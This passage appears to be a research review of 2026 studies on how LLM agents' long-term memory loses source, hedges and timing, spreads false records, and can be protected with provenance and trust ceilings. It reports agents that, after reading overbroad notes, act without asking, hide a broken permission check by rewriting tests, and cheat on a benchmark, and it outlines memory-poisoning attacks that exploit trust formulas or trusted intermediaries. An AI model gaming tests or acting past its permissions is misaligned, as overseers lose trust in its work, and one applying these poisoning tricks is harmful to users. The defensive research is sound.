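| The claim alone with the most restrictive label, whoever made it | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim alone with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two rates in the first row are bound to be similar, because the agent saw the same words in both cases. The general warning and the blanket label made agents act less often, but no more selectively. Correct labels did make them selective, perhaps partly because the prompt explained what each label allowed.

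Zhan and colleagues then tested a complete system. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, another model, Qwen3.7-Max, traced each memory to its source message in the conversation, and ordinary code turned the sender's role into a label. The agent took an unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed about 40% of the authorised tasks either way, partly because a label can't restore a claim that the system never stored.

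Some of these cases came from conversations that the researchers had also used to choose the models. On the 70 cases they had held back, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to 0. They ran each combination only once and used adapted prompts instead of the actual products, so the figures aren't failure rates for Mem0 or Letta. The labels also record permission rather than truth, so a user's mistaken claim about their own booking still gets the most permissive label.

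### Losing the degree of confidence

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examined how memory products rewrite casual remarks and what agents then do with the result. In one test, a user mentioned in passing that Alice "made admin last Friday", meaning she now had administrator access. Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Mem0 and LangMem turned all five tested versions of the remark into flat statements.

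Most of these remarks were informal, although Kwon describes them as hedged. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" expresses no doubt, so the stored version mainly loses who said it. A smaller test of another product, Zep, used real hedges. Zep never stored the claim as unqualified fact when someone was "probably" an administrator (0 of 12), but usually did when the promotion was a rumour (11 of 12). *Explicit, Not Longer* cites earlier work in which 55% of memories taken from conversational hearsay lost their indication of how well established the claim was, compared with 7% of those from business email.

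Kwon then tested which details of a memory influence an agent's decisions. The agent controlled access to files, and its memory listed Alice as having administrator rights when she was only allowed to view files. The table shows how often five models gave her access that she shouldn't have had. An agent that always believed the false record would do so 81% of the time, because of the mix of requests.

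| Wording of the false memory | Wrongly granted requests, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% for all five |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same, attributed to "the system of record" | 81% for all five |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 68–81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0–40% |
| Rumour has it that Alice is an admin | 0–40% |
| Alice is recorded as an admin, but nobody ever checked | 0–1% |

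The models responded much more to confident wording than to the named source. In a further test, a confident false memory that gave Alice too few rights made all three models refuse legitimate requests, so they weren't simply inclined to grant access. Believing the forged "system of record" is understandable, since the agent had no way to check it. But a user's unsupported statement should usually count for less than an official record, and four of the five models gave the two about the same weight.

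Adding an "unverified" tag gave uneven results. In a similar task about approving expenses, a note that nobody had reconciled the remaining budget reduced wrong decisions from 67% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but left GPT-4o mini's at 66%. In the access task, when the memory was correct, the tag led Claude Haiku 4.5 to refer 74% of requests to someone else unnecessarily. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory prevented bad decisions only because it made every model refer every request.

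Adding a second source worked much better. When Kwon also gave three of the models a directory showing Alice's true rights, they made the right decision every time. But the prompt described the directory as authoritative, and the directory was always correct. The test therefore shows that an agent can use a good source to correct a bad memory, but it doesn't show whether an agent could choose between two doubtful sources.

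Instructing the system to keep any hedge in the original remark when it writes a memory also helped. Wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that people had made confidently. The instruction wouldn't stop a liar, who could write a false statement without hedging.

The scenarios were small and artificial. The main comparison used 72 requests per wording for each model, and several other tests used fewer. The models' randomness was set to a minimum, so the percentages describe these particular cases and don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in practice. Newer models may read hedges better. For wordings based on hearsay, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, while the five models in the main test averaged between 27% and 54%.

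### Losing the time at which a claim held

Kwon also tested conversations in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost her rights. If the conversation included the loss of rights, Mem0 and LangMem both recorded it, and the agent never wrongly granted access. If she lost her rights outside the conversation, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted about 70% of requests.

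A memory system can't record a change it is never told about, but it can preserve signs that a fact may not last. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) studied how systems treat pairs such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first sentence suggests more strongly that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model writing the memory changed the progressive form ("am working") to the simple present ("works") but kept the simple present unchanged. The opposite pattern never occurred.

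Actual memory products did this too. With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the memories, Mem0 flattened 49 of 128 such statements, Graphiti 47 of 95 and Letta 62 of 90. In a separate test, Mem0 removed the words "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually leaving just a date. The study doesn't establish the cause. The models may only be following the convention of writing notes in the simple present, but either way the clue is missing in the next session.

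In the server example, "We're running payroll on the old server for now" might become "Payroll runs on the old server". The agent could use a date to work out how old this information is, but not how likely the arrangement was to change. That likelihood can matter as much as the original evidence. In the earlier calculation with the colleague's message and the tool's report, a higher chance of a move was enough to reverse the agent's conclusion.

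The verb form in a stored note can affect how models later interpret it. When Panthi and colleagues took Mem0's own notes and changed only "is working" to "works" or a similar verb, three models rated the fact 18 to 37 points more likely to still be true, on a 100-point scale. The effect on actions was less consistent. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user on 64% of "works" notes but only 40% of "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, while Kimi K2.6 acted without checking more often on "is working" notes. The study didn't measure whether acting without checking led to mistakes.

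An instruction to preserve tense eliminated the problem for some writers but made it worse for two others. Storing the user's own words next to the rewritten fact was more reliable. With free-text notes, GLM-5.2 acted on only the "works" version in 23 pairs and on only the "is working" version in 19, so it hardly distinguished them. When the record included the original words, those counts were 113 and 18.

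### What happens when an agent keeps rewriting

All three losses can occur the first time a system writes a memory. Many systems then rewrite their memories whenever something new happens. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied how this rewriting affects lessons that agents draw from earlier tasks.

Their clearest experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write general lessons, which it revised after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved nearly all of them.

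Part of that drop may be due to the choice of puzzles, because a model that has just solved a puzzle won't necessarily solve it again. A broader test with 33 puzzles and ten attempts at each gives a fairer starting point. In that test, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The decline is smaller than in the first experiment, but still large for an agent that had the correct answers throughout.

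Consolidation did help at first in other tests. In a simulated online shop, an agent's success rate was 20% without memory and 64% with lessons from 8 examples, but it was back to 20% with lessons from 128. The researchers also gave a coding agent full control of its own memory while it worked through 400 steps of puzzles:

| Model | Without memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
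| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Each score is based on 50 puzzles, so one puzzle is worth 2 points. Choosing the best of several results also exaggerates the later fall. Comparing the first and last columns is safer, and shows that memory lowered two models' scores, left one unchanged and raised one.

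To find out which part of the process causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. They then tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds.

| What the agent kept | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that it could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could add to but not change | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
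| Lessons that it could only add, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The correct solutions, unchanged | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't clearly support their claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Banning rewriting gained only 7 points, and results for rewritable lessons typically varied by about that much between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20 points, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons were influencing new ones. But hiding them isn't practical, because an agent can't avoid repeating lessons it can't see, and with updates after every eight puzzles, the store eventually outgrew the model's context window. Allowing deletion but not rewriting seems a more useful compromise.

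Even the best set of lessons did worse than the original solutions, so some information is lost when the agent first turns a solution into a lesson. When forced to generalise, the agent often merged puzzles of different types or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Similarly, an agent that manages servers might write, "Once the database has moved, switch off the old server," after several migrations in which nothing else used the old server. That lesson would be wrong if payroll still needed the server.

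Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw histories grow without limit and are hard to combine into something new, so these results don't mean that an agent should keep everything in its prompt. Larger, less frequent updates reduced the damage, probably because the agent could see more examples before deciding which belonged together. An agent that keeps the original records can also use them to correct a bad lesson.

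An automated search for better instructions also recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt instructed the model to treat its lessons as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning about the puzzle. This limits the harm from bad lessons but may also lead the agent to ignore good ones.

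## How errors in self-written memory persist and spread

Suppose the agent's store contains the false note "The database is on the new server". A colleague asks where the database is, the agent answers from the note, and its software saves the answer. The store now contains the mistake twice, even though nobody outside has repeated it, so later searches are more likely to return it.

The same loop can also reduce the share of false records in the store. If the search returns both a correct record and a false one, and the agent relies on the correct one, it saves another correct record. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied whether the loop increases or reduces that share.

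### A model of copying

In the basic experiment, the store starts with 10 records about one invented fact, such as a figure for a made-up company. Some records give the true number, and the rest give it with one digit changed. At each step, the agent retrieves 8 records at random and answers a plain question about the fact, and the software saves the answer as a new record. Nothing is deleted, so the store has 160 records after 150 steps.

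Two quantities describe the process:

- The false share f is the number of false records divided by n, the number of all records.
- The copying probability γ(j/k) is the probability that the agent answers falsely when j of the k records it has retrieved are false.

Let G(f) be the average of γ over all the sets of records that the agent might retrieve. This is the probability that the next answer is false. The store has nf false records before the answer and, on average, nf + G(f) after it, out of n + 1. The expected change in the false share is therefore

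(nf + G(f))/(n + 1) − f = (G(f) − f)/(n + 1)

So the false share tends to rise if the agent's next answer is more likely to be false than a record picked at random from the store. Each answer changes that share less as the store grows. Chen and colleagues write n instead of n + 1, which makes little difference in a large store.

Averaged over 44 invented facts, the larger Gemma 3 model's rate of false answers was 100% when all 8 retrieved records were false, 93% when 7 were, and only 10% when 6 were. Suppose the store starts with 9 false records and 1 true one.

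1. The agent retrieves 8 of the 10 records, so it has an 80% chance of seeing the true one. The probability of a false answer is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 94%. This is above the false share of 90%, so the expected drift is slightly upward.
2. The second answer depends heavily on the first:

| First answer | Store afterwards | False share | Chance that the second answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 10 false, 1 true | 91% | 95% |
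| True | 9 false, 2 true | 82% | 51% |

One true answer reverses the drift, because the agent will then often retrieve two true records together, and Gemma rarely answers falsely when that happens. In two of the actual Gemma runs, the first retrieval returned 7 false records out of 8. The run whose first answer was true ended with 7% of its store false, while the run whose first answer was false ended with 99% false.

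Chen and colleagues calculate a downward drift from this starting point for four of the five models in the main experiment, and they are puzzled that so many runs went up. Their calculation treats the 8 retrieved records as independent draws, which allows the agent to see two or more true records when the store has only one. This makes the drift look more favourable than it is.

### When does a single falsehood spread?

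Now suppose that only one of the n records is false, so f = 1/n. The agent retrieves that record with probability k/n. If it never answers falsely when all the retrieved records are true, the probability that its next answer is false is

G(f) = (k/n) · γ(1/k)

Suppose one of n stored records is false and the agent retrieves k records to answer a question. Let γ(1/k) be the rate at which the agent copies the falsehood when it is among those k records. The chance of a false answer is greater than 1/n, the false share of the store, exactly when γ(1/k) > 1/k. With 8 retrieved records, a lone falsehood therefore tends to spread if the copying rate is above 12.5%. In a store of 10 records, a copying rate of 3% gives a 2.4% chance of a false answer, which is below the false share of 10%, so the falsehood tends to fade. It tends to spread at a copying rate of 20%, which gives a 16% chance of a false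 answer.

The same threshold holds approximately for several false records if they are rare enough that the agent seldom retrieves two at once. It applies to software that saves one answer per step and deletes nothing. The threshold is low because a frequently retrieved record has many chances to be copied. Reading more records at a time lowers the threshold further, though the agent may also be less likely to copy a falsehood when it sees more true records beside it.

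Chen and colleagues tested the threshold with 36 real facts about capital cities, starting each store with one false record in ten. The threshold matched the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs, but this wasn't a forecast made in advance, because they estimated the copying rate from the same runs. The share of false records also fell in most stores, so a rule that always predicted a fall would have been right in as many as 341 runs. The result does show that the threshold works on real facts as well as invented ones.

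Knowledge from training made the models less likely to repeat false records. When every retrieved record was false, they answered falsely 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best. An agent has no such knowledge to protect it on a question like where a particular company keeps its database.

### Why the average run is rare

In the main experiment, five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters each ran 44 times, starting with 9 false records out of 10. Of the 220 runs, 39 ended with at most 31% of the store false, 173 ended with at least 51% false, and 8 ended in between. The average final share of false records was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within 10 percentage points of it, while 150 finished within 10 points of the median, 98%.

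A developer can therefore predict little about a particular agent's store from an average. If the false share across many agents were 79%, most of the stores would be almost entirely false, and some would be nearly clean.

Chen and colleagues expected larger models to do better, but the larger models they tested didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, a combined rate of 85%. A summary figure in the paper gives 0.786 for these larger models, but that number matches the smaller models' rate (173 of 220). Both larger models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show how current models behave.

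### Correct early, and don't ask the store to check itself

The drift equation suggests that corrections work best while the store is small. Adding a true record cuts the false share by about 9% in a store of 10, but by less than 1% in a store of 150. An early correction also changes what the agent retrieves, and so what it writes next.

To test this, Chen and colleagues added 15 true records to each store at different times, with 15 runs for each schedule:

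| When the true records were added | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly throughout | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Neighbouring rows differ by only one or two runs, but the same order appeared in a much larger test of 1,980 runs with 45, 75 or 120 true records. A rule that set only the fraction of the store to be verified would miss this effect, since the three schedules add the same number of true records.

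Another safeguard is a self-consistency filter, which saves a new answer only if it agrees with what the agent already has. Chen and colleagues tried a simple version that required agreement with the majority of the retrieved records. The filter helped or made no difference when the store started out mostly true, but locked the errors in when it started out mostly false. Three models' stores ended on average 73%, 75% and 93% false without the filter, and all three ended at 99.4% with it.

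If 9 of 10 records are false, any 8 of them contain at least 7 false ones, so the filter rejects every true answer. It counts the agent's earlier answers as independent evidence, even though many of them are copies of one mistake. Some products use filters that also take into account how recent, novel or useful an entry is, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to those.

### What the copying model leaves out

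The biggest limitation is that records were retrieved at random, whereas real systems usually rank them by similarity to the question. When Chen and colleagues used such a ranking, it kept returning the same 8 records, so new answers had little influence on what the agent read. With ranking, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% in stores that started with one false record in ten, and rose from 93% to 100% in stores that started with nine in ten false. This test covered only two models with ten runs each per condition, but the effect is large enough that the earlier percentages shouldn't be applied to systems that rank their results.

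The store also never deletes anything, so the true records remain, however outnumbered. In stores that were 90% false, four models answered 13% to 23% of questions correctly from one retrieval. With eight separate retrievals, at least one gave the right answer for 63% to 75% of questions. The agent wouldn't know which of the eight answers to believe, but it could notice that they disagreed. A system that deletes or overwrites records could lose the true records altogether, or could remove the false ones. This model of a store that keeps everything doesn't cover either case.

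Gemma usually gave the true number even when 6 of the 8 records were false, although a model can't know which of two numbers is right for an invented company. This may be because models prefer some numbers to others for reasons unrelated to truth. In stores where Gemma happens to prefer the true number, the share of false records would then fall, and only those stores would supply many observations with few false records. This would also explain why half of Gemma's runs that started with one false record in ten ended mostly false, although its measured copying rate for a lone falsehood was only 3%. The choice of invented fact accounted for far more of the variation between runs than the choice of model did. So the model of the loop seems sound, but a single averaged copying curve probably hides large differences between questions.

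### False rules that come back

The records in this experiment were answers about a single fact. Agents also store rules about how to act, and a false rule can survive less directly, through logs of the agent following it. Suppose an agent has the rule "Once the database has moved, switch off the old server" and logs several migrations in which it does this. An administrator then deletes the rule. If the agent later summarises its logs to find out how it handles migrations, it may write the same rule again.

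Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They compared four kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three open models. They ran each agent through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then tested it on new tasks with its memory frozen.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
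| Records of its earlier attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with fresh guidance written for each task and then thrown away | 59.9% |

Keeping both rules and records did worse than keeping records alone in seven of the nine model-task combinations. All the designs had the same limit on how much they could put in the prompt, so the rules may have crowded out useful records as well as misleading the agent.

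A second comparison better isolates the effect of storage. In both versions the agent wrote guidance for the current task, but in one it also saved the guidance for later. On the household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the gap was much smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%. Discarding the guidance also gave better results in both shopping tests.

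These results favour temporary guidance, but they don't prove that deleted errors return. The evidence for that comes from tracing which earlier rules influenced later ones. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules written from records made while a flagged rule was in use were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. But the agent may simply retrieve certain rules on harder tasks, which would make both the old and new rules look bad. The researchers accept that this is only an association, and they don't report how many rules the percentages are based on.

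They also tested the immediate effect of false rules on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The drop from the wrong rules amounts to about one task, so this test is stronger evidence that correct rules help than that wrong ones hurt.

An agent that throws away all its guidance must repeatedly work out things it already knew. Errors can also return, because the agent still has records of what it did under bad guidance. An administrator who deletes a false rule should therefore mark the affected records too, or the agent may treat them as examples of good practice.

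### Lessons from bad luck

A lesson can mislead an agent even if it describes a real event. Suppose a backup tool that has succeeded in 209 of 240 runs happens to fail on the next one, and the agent writes that it should use another tool after such an error. The failure lowers the tool's success rate only from 87.1% to 86.7%, so it is very little evidence about which tool is better.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents let chance results of this kind influence their next choice. The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that had long track records. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. A model received the record of one previous run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full track record, the result of the previous run and one memory, and chose which tool to use first.

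| Previous run | Memory in the prompt | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| The better tool failed by chance | Lesson from that failure | 11.6% |
| The better tool failed by chance | Lesson from a success of that tool | 0.4% |
| The better tool failed by chance | Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| The worse tool succeeded by luck | Lesson from that success | 0.4% |
| The worse tool succeeded by luck | Irrelevant fact | 0.3% |

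In the first three rows, the agent already knew about the failure, so the lesson gave it no new evidence. The lesson still made the agent much more likely to abandon the better tool. Lucky successes had almost no effect, perhaps because the track record so clearly favoured the other tool.

Three of the lessons that Nakayashiki prints were to switch tools after an error within a run. The later session applied this advice to its first choice in a new run, before any error had occurred. So part of the problem may be that agents apply a reasonable lesson at the wrong moment, though he didn't measure how common this was.

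Some choices of the worse tool may have been rational. In half of the tasks, an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool which had just failed was still broken, and the lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points. In the other half, the track record included a statement that failures were independent, so one failure gave no reason to expect another. The effect in those tasks was about 4 percentage points.

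When each model had its own lesson in the prompt after a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 28% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so it is unclear whether those three wrote more careful lessons or read them more carefully.

The overall rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when Nakayashiki told the writer to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when the writer received the same neutral instructions after successes and failures and was allowed to say that nothing needed to change. Neither change made much difference for Mistral Large 4.

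The agents only named a tool and never ran it, and each read a single lesson once. In longer use, a bad lesson of this kind could persist, because an agent that stops using the better tool also stops collecting the successes that would show the lesson was wrong.

### Notes that the agent applies too widely

Some notes are harmless in the task for which the agent wrote them but dangerous in other tasks. Suppose a user tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation while it deletes old log files. The agent writes "Do not ask for confirmation" in its memory. A month later, it reads this note and switches off an old server without asking.

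Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, separate two ways for this to happen. The agent may write a note that covers more situations than the user meant, or it may read a note with the right limits and apply it beyond them. They had agents go through harmless sessions and write notes, then put those notes into fresh sessions with different tasks. These are some of the results:

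| Earlier session | Later mistake | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User waives confirmation for minor coding chores | Takes a high-stakes everyday action without asking | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 79% |
| User asks for kindness after a painful event | Misses errors in the user's mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| User complains that past feedback let errors through | Claims to find flaws in sound arguments | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
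| Agent correctly updates ten outdated software tests | Alters a correct test so that it no longer detects a broken safeguard | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |

Of 599 permission notes, 93% were rated as already broader than the users' original instructions. When a user instead asked the agent to prioritise speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task.

But more careful notes wouldn't solve the whole problem. When Liang and colleagues gave agents the full transcript of the earlier session, the user's words kept their original context, so any error had to come from how the agent read them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and type of task. Transcripts were about as harmful as notes when the agent had a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions to work through, but much less harmful when it had a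 single decision to make. In the tests with broken safeguards, transcripts clearly increased unsafe actions for only one of the five models.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. On a benchmark where the only way to pass the tests is to violate the task's specification, notes from legitimate test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Claude Fable 5's rate barely moved, from 18% to 19%.

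The researchers designed the later tasks to expose this problem and loaded the notes into every session automatically. A system that searched for relevant notes might not retrieve one about deleting log files when the task was to approve a payment. The percentages therefore measure how agents act once such a note is in the prompt, and ordinary use would probably produce fewer failures. Nearly all the models also came from one company.

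The altered software tests also show how an error can spread beyond the agent's memory. In one case, a faulty permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Across five models, agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 attempts, and in 30 of those they rewrote the test to require that an unknown user be able to delete things. Anyone who later repaired the check would see the test fail and might conclude that the repair was wrong.

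## Tracking where a memory came from and limiting trust accordingly

Suppose the agent reads a stranger's web post that confidently states that the database is on the new server. If the agent copies the claim into its memory, later sessions may rely on it as they would on an administrator's report. To prevent this, several researchers propose that an agent should never trust an entry more than its source, however confident the wording.

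For a plain copy or summary, the ceiling on trust agrees with the earlier result that a note can't be better evidence than the best report that might have produced it. Choosing a number for the ceiling is harder, as is keeping that number attached to a claim while the agent rewrites it.

### How Nous updates a belief

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests the idea with a memory system called Nous. For each question, such as which server the database is on, Nous stores a probability for every answer it knows of. When a report names the answer o, Nous multiplies the probability of each answer v by

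L(v) = r if v = o, and L(v) = (1 − r)/(k − 1) otherwise,

then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reliability of the report and k is the number of possible answers. If there are two servers at even odds, a report with a reliability of 0.9 raises the one it names to 90%. An answer that Nous hasn't met before joins the list with a small starting probability.

The formula made no clear difference on ordinary conversations. Singh tested 385 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark, replacing the formula with a rule that always accepts the latest report. The simpler rule scored 72.5 to the formula's 69.6 when a language model graded the answers, and 36.3 to 36.8 on word overlap. People in these conversations seldom contradict each other, and Nous had given every report the same reliability.

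Singh then tested Nous on invented sequences of contradictory reports. Always believing the latest report gave the current answer 74% of the time. Nous found it 67% of the time when all reports were assigned the same fixed reliability, and every time when each report carried its source's true reliability. So the formula was useful only when the agent could tell better reports from worse ones.

A real agent has to estimate those reliabilities. Singh had a language model do this from the wording, with low values for phrases like "I think" and high ones for "confirmed". In 60 short scenarios where confident statements tended to be true, Nous again answered every one correctly, while a language model that read all the statements in order scored 90%. But Nous got every scenario wrong when the true statement was hedged and the false one was confident. Anyone who wants the agent to believe a falsehood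 can exploit this by stating it with authority. False statements written in that style received an average reliability of 0.96.

### Taking the lower of two numbers

Singh's remedy is to give each channel, such as web pages or messages from the user, its own level of trust, and to set

r = min(trust in the origin, confidence of the wording).

A hedge can still lower the weight of a report, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's ceiling.

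In a simulated attack, four trusted reports established a true belief, and up to 50 false reports then arrived through a channel trusted at 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the lower-of-two rule. A single false report was enough to overturn the belief when the memory used the latest report or weighed reports by wording alone, and ten were enough when it used the majority. Singh found that the lower-of-two rule protected the belief when the channel was trusted at 0.5 or below, but failed above about 0.55.

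It also failed every time the false claim first passed through a trusted intermediary, such as a tool that had read the attacker's text, because the claim then took on the tool's high trust. The attack's success rate returned to 0% when the simulation gave the claim the trust of its original source instead. Singh describes tracking the original source as a requirement but doesn't build it, and the system was also given the trust levels in advance.

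The rule can lower accuracy when honest people use low-trust channels. When true corrections came through a channel trusted at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%. Accuracy was 88% in scenarios with few conflicting reports and 21% in the noisiest ones.

### A trust of 0.2 can turn a report against itself

A low number in this formula doesn't simply tell the agent to ignore a source. With two possible answers, a reliability of 0.2 makes a report evidence against itself, as with the misleading sources discussed earlier. The table gives the likelihood ratio, r(k − 1)/(1 − r), for different numbers of answers:

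| Reliability r | 2 answers | 3 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The neutral point, where the ratio is 1, is r = 1/k.

This explains why even 50 false reports couldn't outweigh the trusted ones. With two possible answers, each report trusted at 0.2 divides the odds of the answer it gives by 4, so more false reports make the agent more certain of the truth. The boundary Singh found also fits a question with two answers. If the four trusted reports each have a reliability of 0.9, 50 false ones outweigh them once the channel's trust is above about 0.54.

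The protection weakens as the number of possible answers grows. Suppose there are three servers, all equally likely at first, and the false reports come through a channel trusted at 0.5. Each false report doubles the odds of the false answer against the true one, so 17 of them outweigh four reports of the true answer with a reliability of 0.9. Because Nous adds every new answer to its list, someone could also deliberately lower the neutral point by mentioning servers that don't exist.

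When there are only two possible answers, an attacker could exploit the reversal by telling the truth. Four reports with a reliability of 0.9 give odds of 6,561 to 1 for the correct server. If seven messages then name the same server through a channel trusted at 0.2, they divide those odds by 4⁷, or 16,384, leaving the agent 71% confident in the wrong one. Singh's simulated attackers only asserted the false answer, so this attack couldn't have come up in the simulation.

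Hedged statements cause the same problem. Singh's wording model gave them an average reliability of 0.23. Under the lower-of-two rule, a trusted colleague's "I think the database was moved to the new server" would lower an agent's confidence that it had moved from 50% to 23%. A tentative remark should count for less than a firm one, but it shouldn't normally make the agent less confident in what the remark says. Some of the lost accuracy on true corrections may have the same cause, since with two possible answers, a true correction given a reliability of 0.3 does more harm than no correction.

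A safer way to read a trust score t is as the probability that the source knows the answer, with the source otherwise guessing evenly among all k answers. The likelihood ratio is then

1 + kt/(1 − t),

which is exactly 1 when t = 0 and never falls below it. With two answers and t = 0.2, the ratio is 1.5.

But this brings back the problem of volume, because 22 such reports would outweigh the four trusted ones if the agent treated them as independent. So the agent also needs to limit the total weight a channel can contribute. Fifty posts that one person could have written should count for little more than one, because they may not be independent evidence. The same applies to six people repeating a chat message.

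### Carrying an origin through derived entries

The failure with the trusted intermediary shows that a ceiling on trust is only as reliable as the record of where each claim came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, recommends that every entry include its source type, time, the agent that wrote it, supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, confidence and history of changes. Without this information, a later check can examine only what the entry states.

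Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, build part of this record into the structure of the store. Their system, MemIR, keeps three kinds of entry apart:

- Evidence is the original text of a conversation.
- Cues are names, times and topics that help the search find things.
- Claims are statements that a language model has derived from the evidence.

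MemIR requires every cue and claim to link to at least one passage of evidence, and it treats only claims as facts. If a search finds a passage or a name, MemIR uses it only through a linked claim and discards it if there is none. The answering model receives each claim with its evidence and any attached times. In one example, the store contained an earlier plan for 3 pm and a later change to 4 pm. MemIR used the change as direct evidence and kept the earlier plan only for contrast.

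On BEAM-100K, a benchmark with very long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, and the best of five other systems averaged 40.7. For resolving contradictions, the scores were 32.3 and 20.6. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, MemIR scored 70.2, below the leading system's 74.8.

MemIR records origins but doesn't rate them, so a stranger's post and an administrator's check would both qualify as evidence. This matters because a false entry can come with source text that supports it but is itself wrong. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested a consistency check from a defence called A-MemGuard on such entries in memory shared between agents. The check rejected at most 1% of them with three of four model families, and 18% with the fourth.

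MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, designed to resist planted memories, carries a rating from each entry to whatever the agent derives from it. Each entry has a risk label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page). When the agent writes a new entry c, the system lists the entries the agent had in its prompt as possible parents and gives each parent p a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new text. The new label is

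label(c) = the highest label(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ,

where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. An entry is therefore at least as risky as its riskiest influential parent. By repeating the argument one step at a time, Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites, provided that every link in the chain is above the threshold.

In MemLineage's main example, an agent summarises an external document in one session and reads only the summary in the next, where it proposes to send an email. A digital signature on the summary proves that it came from a trusted writer but not what the writer had read, so a system that checks only signatures allows the email. MemLineage still treats the summary as external and blocks the email. In live tests of this workflow, GPT-5.3 Codex went ahead in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with it. With so few trials,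 the failure rate with protection could still be as high as about 16%.

The proof depends on the weights, which can be wrong. The simplest method gives full weight to everything in the prompt. This misses nothing in the prompt, but one irrelevant web page can cause a harmless summary to be labeled external. A second language model can instead judge how much each parent mattered. In one scripted test, the weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% with each rewrite, so the fifth link has a weight of only 0.22 and a threshold of 0.3 would miss it.

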